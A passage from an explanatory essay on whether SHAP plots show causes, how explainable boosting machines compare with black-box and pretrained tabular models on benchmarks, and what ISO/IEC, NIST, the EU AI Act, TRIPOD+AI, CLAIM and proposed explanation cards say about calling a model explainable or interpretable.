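Testing whether an input causes an outcome takes a different kind of study. When researchers have measured everything that might affect both, they can use a method such as double machine learning. Dillon and colleagues used it to test whether ad spend affected renewal. They predicted both from the other inputs, then checked whether the parts they couldn't predict were related. They correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method wrongly estimated a large negative effect because nobody had measured customers' need for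 the product. To measure that effect, the company would have to give out some discounts at random. For the chemotherapy model, the equivalent would be a trial that gave randomly chosen patients a drug to raise their white cell count.

Some researchers try to account for causes in the attributions instead. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses an algorithm called PC to infer from the data which inputs affect which others, estimates how strong those effects are, and adjusts the SHAP values to match. It reports more accurate attributions on simulated data with known causes. But PC assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the measured variables, which isn't true of the subscription business.

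SHAP can also play a small part in a study that gets its causal assumptions from elsewhere. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* first used an assumption of statistical independence to recover hidden sources of disease from patients' records. It then trained models to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones, used SHAP only to rank the causes, and compared the top 20 with a reference list. Any causal conclusion depends on the method used to recover the sources and on the quality of the list.

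Many papers present their SHAP results only as hypotheses. Luo and colleagues, who studied brain haemorrhage, drew a diagram of possible pathways from patients' characteristics and scans to poor outcomes, and used a variant of SHAP to examine borderline patients. They say that readers should treat the results as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory". This is fair, but the passage's heading, "SHAP and causal inference analysis", could lead a hurried reader to expect stronger evidence.

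### Would a stricter label prevent the mistake?

The online notes *Prediction v.s. causal inference* cite Lin and colleagues (2021) for the observation that people often mistake the contributions of inputs in prediction models for causal effects. This applies to regression coefficients as much as to SHAP values. If journals allowed "interpretable" only for readable models, fewer readers might assume that a SHAP plot shows how a disease works, but people would still misread regression coefficients in the same way.

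Even a perfect readable model can mislead in this way. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have diabetes, half have just eaten breakfast, and the two are unrelated. Diabetes raises blood sugar by one unit above normal, and so does breakfast. Then the model

diabetes = blood sugar − breakfast

is right every time, where blood sugar counts units above normal and breakfast is 1 for patients who have eaten. Its coefficient for breakfast is −1, which looks as if breakfast prevents diabetes. In truth the model subtracts breakfast to remove its effect on the blood sugar reading. SHAP has the same problem, since under the marginal rule every patient who has eaten gets −0.5 for breakfast.

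*cc-Shapley* (2026) uses an example with a similar structure and calls an input like breakfast a suppressor. It warns that a negative Shapley value can mean either suppression or a real reduction in the outcome, and that telling them apart requires causal knowledge. A doctor who sees the readable model's whole formula might work out why it subtracts breakfast, which would be much harder from a bar for breakfast in a SHAP plot. But she would still need to know that food raises blood sugar, which neither the formula nor the plot shows.

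More precise sentences would probably help more than a stricter label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes three statements from applied papers as unjustified.

- An input caused the prediction to be positive.
- Raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's attribution.
- One input is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

It groups all three under causal misinterpretation, but only the last is about the world. The other two are about the model, so rerunning it with a changed input would test them but not the last one. An author who replaced "for the underlying phenomenon" with "for this model's predictions" would avoid the error and could still use a black-box model and call it "interpretable".

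Some recent papers already warn against reading SHAP values as causal effects. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on fertility treatment, states under the heading "Interpretability versus causality" that a high SHAP value for embryo quality is no evidence that improving embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. In *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, on calcium deposits in the arteries of the heart, the warning also appears in the caption of the SHAP plot, where readers who only skim the figures will see it.

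A paper can warn against reading SHAP values as causes and, a few sentences later, suggest a use that requires causal knowledge. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, on patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, states that its SHAP values are not evidence of causes and that influential inputs may only be markers of severe disease. It then suggests that such explanations could help to guide earlier monitoring or "therapeutic optimization strategies", subject to further validation. A good prediction is enough for deciding to monitor a high-risk patient more closely, but choosing a different treatment because of an input in the SHAP plot requires knowing what that treatment would do, which SHAP values do not show.

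## Whether a readable model can match the black box

The problems with SHAP plots matter much less if a team never needed a black box. A hospital that follows Rudin's advice loses no accuracy if a readable model predicts as well as the black box, but if it predicts clearly worse, doctors will miss some patients whom the black box would have caught. How well a readable model predicts depends partly on the data and partly on which readable models a team tries.

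### How an explainable boosting machine works

The readable models in clinical papers are usually logistic regressions and single decision trees. A stronger candidate is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model built from small trees. Its predecessor appeared in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, which compared ways of fitting an additive model's curves and found that shallow trees, averaged and boosted, worked best unless the data had very many inputs. Older additive models used splines (smooth pieces joined end to end), which *GAM(E) Changer or Not?* (2022) describes as often too smooth for real data.

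An EBM adds trees one at a time, as XGBoost does, but at first each tree may use only one input. The program fits a small tree to age alone, adds a fraction of its correction to the model, moves on to the next input, and cycles through all the inputs thousands of times. The trees for age then add up to a single curve. For the best results, *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the software, recommends 5,000 rounds, a learning rate of 0.01 (so the model adds 1% of each tree's correction) and 100 repetitions on different samples of the data. With the nine inputs of the chemotherapy study, that could mean 4.5 million small corrections, but a doctor would see only nine curves.

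The program then looks for pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining error and adds a limited number of them as two-way tables. With a table for smoking and blood pressure, an EBM could reproduce the clinic's decision tree exactly, which a purely additive model can't do. An EBM can't represent interactions among three or more inputs. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, adds that the program may overlook a pair that is informative together if neither input predicts much by itself.

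A doctor reading an EBM sees one curve per input and one coloured grid per pair, and adds up a value from each. The curves look like SHAP dependence plots without the vertical spread, because the model calculates its prediction directly from them. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is in log-odds. This is one reason *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* questions whether even these models are as easy to read as people assume.

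### The case against a trade-off

In the best-known test of additive models against black boxes, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and tested each model on data held back from training, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

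*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also compares how the additive models' plots look to a reader. It reports that the EBM and IGANN, which fits its curves with a neural network, did best when accuracy and readability both counted. Mathias Kraus, who worked on the paper, also helped create IGANN, so its good result deserves an independent check.

Readable models can still perform worse than black boxes, even without a strict trade-off. An earlier study by the same group, *GAM(E) Changer or Not?*, gives an idea of the gaps, using 12 datasets and mostly default settings. The table shows its F1 scores for five yes-or-no tasks. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

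| Task | Cases | Logistic regression | EBM | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the water safe to drink? | 3,276 | 0.464 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| Will the patient have a stroke? | 5,110 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Will the customer leave? | 7,043 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Will the borrower repay? | 10,459 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Is income above $50,000? | 32,561 | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.867 |

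The EBM was never more than 0.002 behind gradient boosting. A black-box neural network did best on the water data, scoring 0.646 against 0.634 for the best readable model, but both scores varied between test samples by about as much as the gap between them. Logistic regression was far behind on the same data, so a team that tried no other readable model would have wrongly concluded that it needed a black box.

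The stroke row is weak evidence about whether a readable model can match the black box. Seven of the 11 models scored exactly 0.928, probably because they predicted "no stroke" for almost everyone. Models that have learned very little can tie whether or not readability reduces accuracy.

### Where the gap stands in late 2026

Newer comparisons are larger, and some are less favourable to readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually came first. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which would do best. Since most clinical papers predict yes-or-no outcomes, researchers should probably try several readable models before giving up on them.

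That study included no black-box models, but *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 tabular datasets and found no significant average difference in performance between additive models and neural networks. However, it also cites studies in which tree ensembles outperformed neural networks on tabular data, so it did not compare additive models with the strongest alternatives.

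TabArena, a public leaderboard, does include those rivals. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected its 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 in *TabArena* and rated models with the Elo system from chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full table of 99 entries as of the end of October 2026. The last column below shows how much lower the best entry's error was, on average, than each model's.

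| Model | Elo | Best entry's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% |

All but the first are the best-performing versions after tuning and blending several settings. By the Elo formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and the EBM should beat the linear model on about 82%. Elo reflects how often a model wins but not by how much, so the last column is more useful for judging how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model. As a rough conversion, if an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM's would be about 0.904 and Kumo-Tabular's about 0.917.

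With default settings, the EBM's disadvantage almost disappears. It scores 1,192, against 1,209 for XGBoost and 1,184 for LightGBM, and beats even the tuned random forests. Two of the four clinical papers compared earlier, on brain haemorrhage and spinal surgery, kept a random forest. Judging by these scores, an EBM would have been at least as good a choice.

The EBM does much worse on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity. It scores 1,150 there to LightGBM's 1,515, so LightGBM should beat it about 89% of the time. EBMs can therefore lead the readable models on such tasks and still be well behind the black boxes. The leaderboard's EBM is also a little harder to read than an ordinary one, because Erickson and colleagues average models trained on different parts of the data and then blend models with different settings.

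The leading entries are pretrained models, neural networks already trained on other tables, often artificial ones. Given a hospital's records and a new patient, such a network predicts the outcome without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that one of them, TabPFN-3, beat the boosted ensemble CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. According to a rule of thumb in *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, boosted trees are still the better choice for yes-or-no outcomes with more than about 44,000 cases.

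Pretrained models are harder to follow than XGBoost. They have no trees to print, and each prediction depends on the whole table of earlier patients. The fast, exact version of SHAP doesn't work on them either, because it needs trees. An EBM is still close to boosted trees in accuracy on yes-or-no tasks, but the best black boxes are now further ahead. The strict view therefore probably means giving up more accuracy than it did when Rudin proposed it in 2018.

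### When a simple model should exist

An average over 51 datasets can't tell a team what will happen on its own data. The theory of Rashomon sets, the groups of models that predict about equally well, offers some guidance. Its central step takes one line. Let y be a patient's true outcome, f the black box's prediction and g a readable model's prediction. Then

|y − g| ≤ |y − f| + |f − g|

If the two models' predictions differ by 2 percentage points on average, the readable model's average error can be at most 2 points larger than the black box's. A team willing to accept that increase would count both models in the same Rashomon set.

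The argument therefore depends on readable models performing nearly as well as the black box, and sometimes they can't. Suppose an illness strikes only patients who have exactly one of two risk factors. A black box can learn this pattern perfectly, but no additive model can be right about more than three of the four kinds of patient. An EBM could capture the pattern with one two-way table, but Krishnamoorthy warns that an EBM may overlook pairs like this, where neither factor predicts anything by itself.

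A simple model is more likely to do well when outcomes are noisy. A team can't directly measure its Rashomon set, the set of models that fit its data about equally well, but it can train several very different algorithms. If they all score about the same, the set is evidently large and may include a readable model.

### A case with ten kinds of model

This happened in a study of heart attacks. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. They trained ten models and decided in advance that a difference in AUC of less than 0.005 would not matter.

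| Model | AUC with 37 inputs | AUC with 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL (pretrained) | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The EBM matched XGBoost and was 0.001 behind the best model. Statistical tests confirmed that it trailed none of the other nine models by 0.005 or more. It scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes. Logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind TabICL.

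The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUCs near 0.89, and all ten models reached that level when they were given two more inputs, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both are often consequences of a heart attack rather than early signs of one. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, which is 50 times the gap between the EBM and the best model.

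At a single cut-off, the EBM built by Bin Tareaf and colleagues detected 75.4% of the women's heart attacks and 89.0% of the men's. Because the model was readable, they could edit the parts that used sex. They also adjusted the starting score for each group, and together the changes almost closed the gap. Separate cut-offs for men and women did nearly as well, and they worked just as well for XGBoost, so the repair didn't depend on a readable model. Readability did make it easier to see how sex affected the predictions, through interactions with age, general health and smoking.

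The study is good evidence that a readable model can match a black box on noisy health surveys. It is weaker evidence that one can match the newest black boxes, because the two pretrained models it tested, TabICL and TabPFN v2, are about 650 to 700 Elo points below Kumo-Tabular on the TabArena leaderboard.

### Readable in name only

An EBM with 37 inputs has 37 curves, plus its two-way tables. Nobody seems to have measured how many curves a doctor can keep track of. The closest evidence is the apartment-price experiment, where seeing a linear model's coefficients helped members of the public predict its output when there were two but not when there were eight. This suggests that 37 curves may be too many for a busy doctor.

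Researchers usually measure interpretability by counting parts of the model instead of testing whether readers understand it. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas count the inputs a model uses, the interactions between them, and the inputs whose effect changes direction, then search for models that are accurate and have low counts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses measures such as tree size, but notes that there is no consistent, objective way to compare interpretability across different types of model. These counts can show that one EBM is simpler than another, but not that either is simple enough for a reader to understand.

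Some of a readable model's accuracy comes from having more parts. Krishnamoorthy built a classifier with a fixed limit on its number of parts and tested it on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. Its average AUC was within 0.014 of tuned boosted ensembles, and it had 14 to 28 times fewer parts. The EBM was slightly but significantly more accurate, and its lookup tables were much larger. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) compares additive models, including on data with very many inputs. A model restricted to 50 inputs did worse than other additive models, while a version with 500 inputs, which has more curves than most people would read, was among the best.

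The heart study fits this pattern. The EBM scored only 0.001 lower than the best black box, but cutting its inputs from 37 to 15 lowered its score by about 0.02. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose the 15 because people could report them without a clinician, so a different 15 might have lowered the score less. Still, on data like these, shortening a model may reduce accuracy more than making it readable in principle.

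Two-way tables cause another difficulty, which *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes. Once a model includes interactions, there is more than one way to divide an effect between the curves and the tables. The clinic's tree can be written as

risk = 10 + 20S + 10H + 20SH

where S (smoking) and H (high blood pressure) are 1 or 0, as before. It can also be written as

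risk = 10 + 40S + 10H − 20S(1 − H)

Both formulas give the same four predictions, but the curve for smoking rises by 20 points in the first and 40 in the second. A doctor who looked only at the curve would get two different impressions of the same model. Researchers can prevent this by agreeing on a rule for the division, but readers then need to know it.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) also found that different programs can fit different curves to the same data. A doctor who reads one additive model correctly learns how that model works, but an equally accurate model might have different curves.

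Deep trees are readable in a more limited way. In a tree ten questions deep, with up to 1,024 leaves, a doctor could follow one patient's path and check that prediction without knowing what the tree does for most other patients.

A few recent models only look readable. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI coding agents designed new models and scored them on 157 interpretability tests. One of these models, HingeEBM, shows a simple formula while a hidden EBM corrects the formula's errors. It predicted much more accurately than a decision tree with four leaves and passed the same share of the tests, 71%. But a doctor who worked through the displayed formula would not always get the model's prediction, so by the strict view's standard, HingeEBM is a black box with an explanation.

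### Images, text and molecules

Almost all of this evidence concerns tables, where each column means something by itself. The brightness of one pixel in a photograph means almost nothing without its neighbours, and if a dog moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixels change. An additive model would give each pixel its own curve, and the sum of those curves could not describe a dog. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate, and that deep neural networks are generally best where data are plentiful.

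A readable model can still do well on images or text if a neural network first turns them into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), logistic regression on the largest embeddings was right 87.2% of the time and TabPFN 85.8%. But nobody knows what the numbers in an embedding mean, so readers can follow only the regression's arithmetic, as with the regression on wavelet features in the brain haemorrhage study.

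If a chemist describes each molecule by the substructures it contains, the data form an ordinary table, and an additive model has one term for each substructure. If a neural network instead learns its own description from the molecule's structure, the chemist has the same problem as with images. Choosing the readable description may reduce accuracy somewhat, so a fair test would compare an additive model on substructures with the best network, rather than with a black box that uses the same substructures.

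### Before saying that a black box was needed

A paper that claims a black box was necessary should report how well a modern readable model did on the same patients. For tabular data, that means testing at least an EBM and a logistic regression, with the same inputs and as much tuning as the black box. The paper should also report how many curves and tables the EBM had, because an EBM too long to read is not much of an alternative.

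They should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did, and then show that the black box's advantage is larger than that. This is difficult in a small study. With 296 test patients, about 31% of whom have the outcome, an AUC of 0.9 is uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction, according to a standard approximation. Comparing two models on the same patients reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a lead of 0.005 would still mean very little. A tie in a study that small wouldn't prove that the readable model is as good, either.

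In the chemotherapy study, XGBoost's AUC was almost 0.1 higher than logistic regression's, a difference too large to be chance. But standard logistic regression fits only a straight line to each input, and Ding and colleagues' SHAP plot shows a sharp bend for white cell count. An EBM could fit that bend with a single curve. Training one on the same 691 patients would show how much of the difference comes from bends like this, which a doctor could read, and how much requires the 200 trees.

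## Proposed standards for calling a model explainable or interpretable

A team that keeps its black box because it outperforms a good readable model still has to decide what to call it. Standards bodies, lawmakers, medical researchers and a blogger have offered guidance. Only the lawmakers' rules are binding, and they concern what people must be able to do with a system's output, so they don't settle whether a paper's title should say "explainable" or "interpretable".

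### Definitions from ISO/IEC and NIST

The most direct attempt to standardize the vocabulary is TS 6254, from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025). Its introduction describes a problem of "terminological inconsistency" and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term for everything that others discuss as explainability, interpretability or transparency. ISO/IEC published it in September 2025 as a voluntary Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It costs 204 Swiss francs, which few authors will pay to check a definition.

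TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Authors who use the word in this sense have to say which audience they mean. Ding and colleagues' SHAP plots alone wouldn't show that their chemotherapy model was explainable to oncologists.

In a draft circulated in March 2025, ISO/IEC defines a model as having "intrinsic interpretability" if its structure or content represents its decision process in an intelligible way. According to a note in the draft, a set of millions of parameters usually doesn't qualify. A model without this property is an "opaque box", while a "closed box" is a system from which outsiders can get only the outputs. Under these definitions, which separate the two meanings of "black box", COMPAS is a closed box and the chemotherapy model is an opaque box.

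By these definitions, Ding and colleagues built an opaque box and added post hoc, feature-based explanations. They could not call the model intrinsically interpretable, although the draft sets no maximum size for such models. The draft defines an "interpretation" as what results when a person understands the reasons for a decision, so researchers who study SHAP plots may reach interpretations without making the model more interpretable.

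In the draft, an explanation can give a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the model used it. In the earlier hospital example, smoking is recorded twice, and the conditional version of SHAP gives half of the credit to an entry that the model never uses. This is wrong as a rationale but could pass as a justification, because the two entries always agree and either is enough to determine the output. If an author writes only that SHAP "explains" a model, readers can't tell which kind of reason they are getting.

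The draft names one property that authors could measure, behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is close to the prediction test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. An annex on concerns and limitations covers confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload and excessively persuasive explanations. These are sensible worries, given the experiment in which fluent prose made bad electricity forecasts seem reliable to language models. But ISO/IEC labels the annex "informative", so it contains no requirements.

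The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary. It distinguishes the two terms roughly as Broniatowski did, using explainability for a system's mechanisms and interpretability for what its output means for the system's purpose. It recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models and interpret the output in context, but it doesn't prescribe a method or a pass mark. A boosted model could be interpretable in this sense without SHAP, if its makers told doctors what a high score meant for the next cycle of treatment. SHAP plots would instead count towards explainability, to the extent that they describe the mechanism correctly. Because a model could qualify as interpretable under ISO/IEC but not NIST, or the reverse, an author can't satisfy both just by calling it "interpretable".

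### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the only proposal here with legal force, and it defines neither "explainable" nor "interpretable". Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, who use them professionally, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, must meet this requirement. According to Günther and colleagues, the instructions that come with a system must, where applicable, describe the technical features relevant to explaining its output and give deployers the information they need to interpret it.

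Article 13 uses "interpret" to describe what a deployer does with a system's output. A boosted model could meet the requirement with or without SHAP, and a readable model could fail it if its instructions were poor. Complying with Article 13 therefore gives a company no basis in the Act for advertising its model as "interpretable."

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. SHAP could help explain the main elements but not the system's role, because a loan applicant can't learn from a plot whether an employee reviewed the score.

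As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 13 yet, because an amending regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

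It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The amendment keeps the original dates for obligations it doesn't specifically address, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, and the Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Article 86 is separate from the requirements for high-risk systems, so one could argue that it already applies. But it covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and Cuatrecasas gives December 2027 as the date for those systems as a class. On that reading, a person refused a loan today can't yet invoke Article 86. They may still have a claim under European data protection law, which requires some explanation of decisions made entirely by automated means.

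Neither article is likely to affect how researchers write. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a team could publish the chemotherapy model without meeting Article 13. If a company sold the model to hospitals as a medical device, it would probably come under the rules for regulated products. Article 86 doesn't cover those products, so it wouldn't help patients in that case.

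Most providers will rely on harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. Once the EU publishes references to them, a provider that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. TS 6254 creates no such presumption, although ISO/IEC wrote it partly to help organisations meet legal requirements.

### Medical guidelines, and a requirement that isn't there

Reporting guidelines affect authors more directly, because journals can ask for a completed checklist. The main one for clinical prediction models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. It has 27 items, many with several parts. The team surveyed researchers, doctors, journal editors and others in two rounds, with 170 and then 200 respondents, and settled the final list at an online meeting. Collins and colleagues describe the items as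 minimum reporting recommendations that don't prescribe how to build a model.

Item 12e of this checklist asks authors to specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate the model's performance and, where relevant, to compare models. Item 14 asks them to describe any approaches they used to address fairness. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) write in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* that these items "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation", but the checklist supports only the part about fairness.

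*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), the longer guidance, doesn't support the claim either. Under item 12e, it discusses how well a model separates people with and without the outcome, and whether its predicted risks match the observed ones. Under item 14, it discusses discrimination by characteristics such as race, gender and age, and the need for representative data. Neither discussion mentions SHAP or any other way of explaining a model, and no other item on the main checklist requires an explanation of the model.

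Zhang and colleagues also cite item 25 to support interpreting inputs with SHAP. That item is a recommendation to give an "overall interpretation" of the study's main results, as any discussion section does. Elsewhere in the article, they correctly describe item 12e as a recommendation to report measures of performance. The error probably won't mislead anyone who opens the checklist, but an author who relied on the article could cite TRIPOD+AI as the reason for a SHAP plot.

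TRIPOD+AI neither permits nor forbids calling a model "interpretable". Under item 1, a title should identify the type of study, the patients and the outcome, and authors who add "interpretable" can't cite the guideline as support. TRIPOD+AI may still do more for understanding a model than a rule about the word would. Under item 22, authors should provide the full model, as a formula, code or some other usable form, so that other people can make predictions for new patients. They can then also test how the model responds when one input changes.

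*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates a checklist for studies of medical images, with input from 72 panel members. Under Item 31, authors who used a method to "explain or interpret" the model's results should describe the method, give the parameters they used, and say how they validated it in their study.

The last part is stricter than it looks, because a team that ran SHAP would have to report a check on the explanations themselves as well as the model's AUC. But Tejani and colleagues don't say what kind of check is enough. They don't define the two words either, and the "or" between them lets authors use whichever they like. CLAIM is voluntary unless a journal insists on it, and authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" to any item, preferably with a reason. CLAIM also doesn't cover radiomics, so the brain haemorrhage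 study falls outside it.

Zhang and colleagues propose stricter tests. Investigators should check that both the overall and the patient-level explanations make clinical sense, and that the influential inputs have a plausible causal link to the outcome. They should also repeat the SHAP analysis, for example on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and fail a model if its top inputs change rank substantially or reverse direction. Zhang and colleagues accept post hoc explanation with these safeguards, but they want readable models as a benchmark.

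This proposal is the most permissive, since a boosted model that passed its tests could be called an "interpretable risk prediction model". But the tests need tightening. One option is to rerun SHAP with different random seeds, which changes nothing for exact TreeSHAP unless the team also retrains the model. The proposal also doesn't define how large a change in rank is "substantial". And a plausible explanation can still hide an absurd model, as the clinic example showed.

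### Rules about words and rules about models

Jon Swain's rules are the easiest to follow because they require no new analysis. In *Interpretability vs. Explainability in Cheminformatics*, he reserves "interpretability" for readable models and readable descriptions of molecules, and "explainability" for post hoc methods. He would also ban "interpret" and "interpretable" for SHAP output, and he asks authors to say whether they are explaining a model, a prediction or something else. One of his example sentences is "The final model is a black box, but its predictions are explainable."

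The blog post's rules are not binding. They clearly rule out calling a boosted model with SHAP "interpretable", but they are too weak on "explainable" because they let authors write "SHAP values explain the prediction" as soon as they have run the software. Swain urges authors to report on the quality of the explanation as well. Without that report, "explain" is as unsupported as "interpretable".

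Hall, Gill and Schmidt took a different approach in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019), which is also voluntary. They worried that companies would use explanations as a faulty safeguard for harmful black boxes. For systems on which lives depend, they recommend combining an interpretable model with explanation methods, debugging and tests for unequal treatment of different groups. Like Leblanc, they treat explanations as an addition to an interpretable model, so running SHAP on a boosted ensemble would not be enough. To follow this advice, a hospital using such an ensemble would have to replace the model as well as change its wording.

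### Explanation cards

In October 2026, Günther and colleagues published a proposal for explanation cards, which present an explanation alongside computed limits and plain statements of what a reader may conclude. They took the idea from model cards, short standard documents that describe a model. An explanation card covers only one prediction and cases like it, and is not a judgment of whether the model is interpretable.

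Their simplest card, for a loan applicant, uses a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case that would get a different result. The applicant learns that the bank's system refused the loan for lack of savings, and that saving 100 Deutschmarks (the currency in the old dataset) would change the outcome. The card also states that the advice holds for any larger sum, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in other facts, such as the applicant's job, could also alter the decision. An applicant who wasn't told these conditions might save the money, open a checking account and be refused again.

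The example for SHAP is a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. To make the card, the provider has to do the following.

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one, and record the range of each input among them.
2. Compute SHAP values for all of these patients and plot them against each input, with this patient's value in red.
3. Fit a line through each plot, as an estimate of that input's effect on the prediction.
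4. For each patient, vary one input across its range, keep the others fixed, and record the model's predictions.
5. Draw two dotted lines that show the largest and smallest changes found in this way.

The fourth step is the check on SHAP. For patient i and input j, the provider calculates the curve

cᵢ(x) = f(patient i with input j set to x) − f(patient i) + φⱼ(patient i)

The curve passes through the patient's SHAP value and rises or falls exactly as the model's prediction does. The upper dotted line joins the highest points of all the curves and the lower one joins the lowest. The SHAP plot is a fair guide to how the model responds if these lines lie close together, but not if they are far apart.

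The earlier two-drug example shows how this could reveal that a plot is misleading. Drug A has a positive SHAP value, even though adding it to drug B lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 40%. Suppose the card covers only patients who take drug B.

| Patient | SHAP value of drug A | Curve without drug A | Curve with drug A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A and B | +3.75 | +13.75 | +3.75 |
| Takes B only | −3.75 | −3.75 | −13.75 |

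The SHAP values rise with drug A, but both dotted lines fall by 10 points. A doctor who saw the lines would know not to trust the plot and could get the right answer from them. If the card also included patients who don't take drug B, the lines would be 52.5 points apart at each end, and the doctor could conclude only that the plot is unreliable.

In the heart disease example, the card shows the doctor that the model classifies the patient as sick, with a score of 0.565, where any positive score means "sick". It lists the limits of the region the analysis covers, including men aged 29 to 62 and resting blood pressure from 112 to 160, and states that the SHAP values "roughly reflect" how age affects the prediction. The model was a boosted ensemble of 100 trees, each three questions deep. The same model produced widely separated lines for the earlier patient, whose SHAP plot for age was misleading.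 A team could therefore have good grounds for calling only some of a model's predictions explained, which is a reason to apply the word to predictions instead of models.

Readers of an ordinary SHAP plot have to know about interactions and suspect that one might be present. The card makes the provider responsible for checking, because the provider has the model and can test it. Günther and colleagues argue that a card could help a provider meet Article 13 and help a deployer prepare the explanation that Article 86 requires. This is their legal analysis, not a regulator's. The provider also keeps a good deal of discretion, because it chooses the region and decides when the lines are too far apart, and the proposal sets no limit. A company selling a product might make these choices in its own favor. But the card prints the region, so a doctor could object that a man of 29 is not similar enough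 to a man of 62.

A card for a model like the one for chemotherapy should need little computing. Trying 20 values of each of nine inputs for 50 patients takes 9,000 predictions per card, a small job for 200 short trees. Software can fill in the text from a template. Designing the card is harder, because each explanation method and each audience needs its own version. The provider must also have records of enough similar patients, and 50 would be 7% of the 691 on whom Ding and colleagues trained their model. For the loan card, finding the safe region in a boosted ensemble would take more work than in the example's single decision tree, where one leaf gives the region.

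The doctor also has to read nine plots for each patient, each more complicated than a standard SHAP plot. Günther and colleagues admit that the SHAP card is rather technical and hope someone will design a simpler one. They leave testing whether cards prevent misreadings to future studies. Until then, the case for cards rests on mathematics, including their theorem about stable SHAP values, and on the reasonable hope that people will read the warnings.

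### One sentence, rewritten

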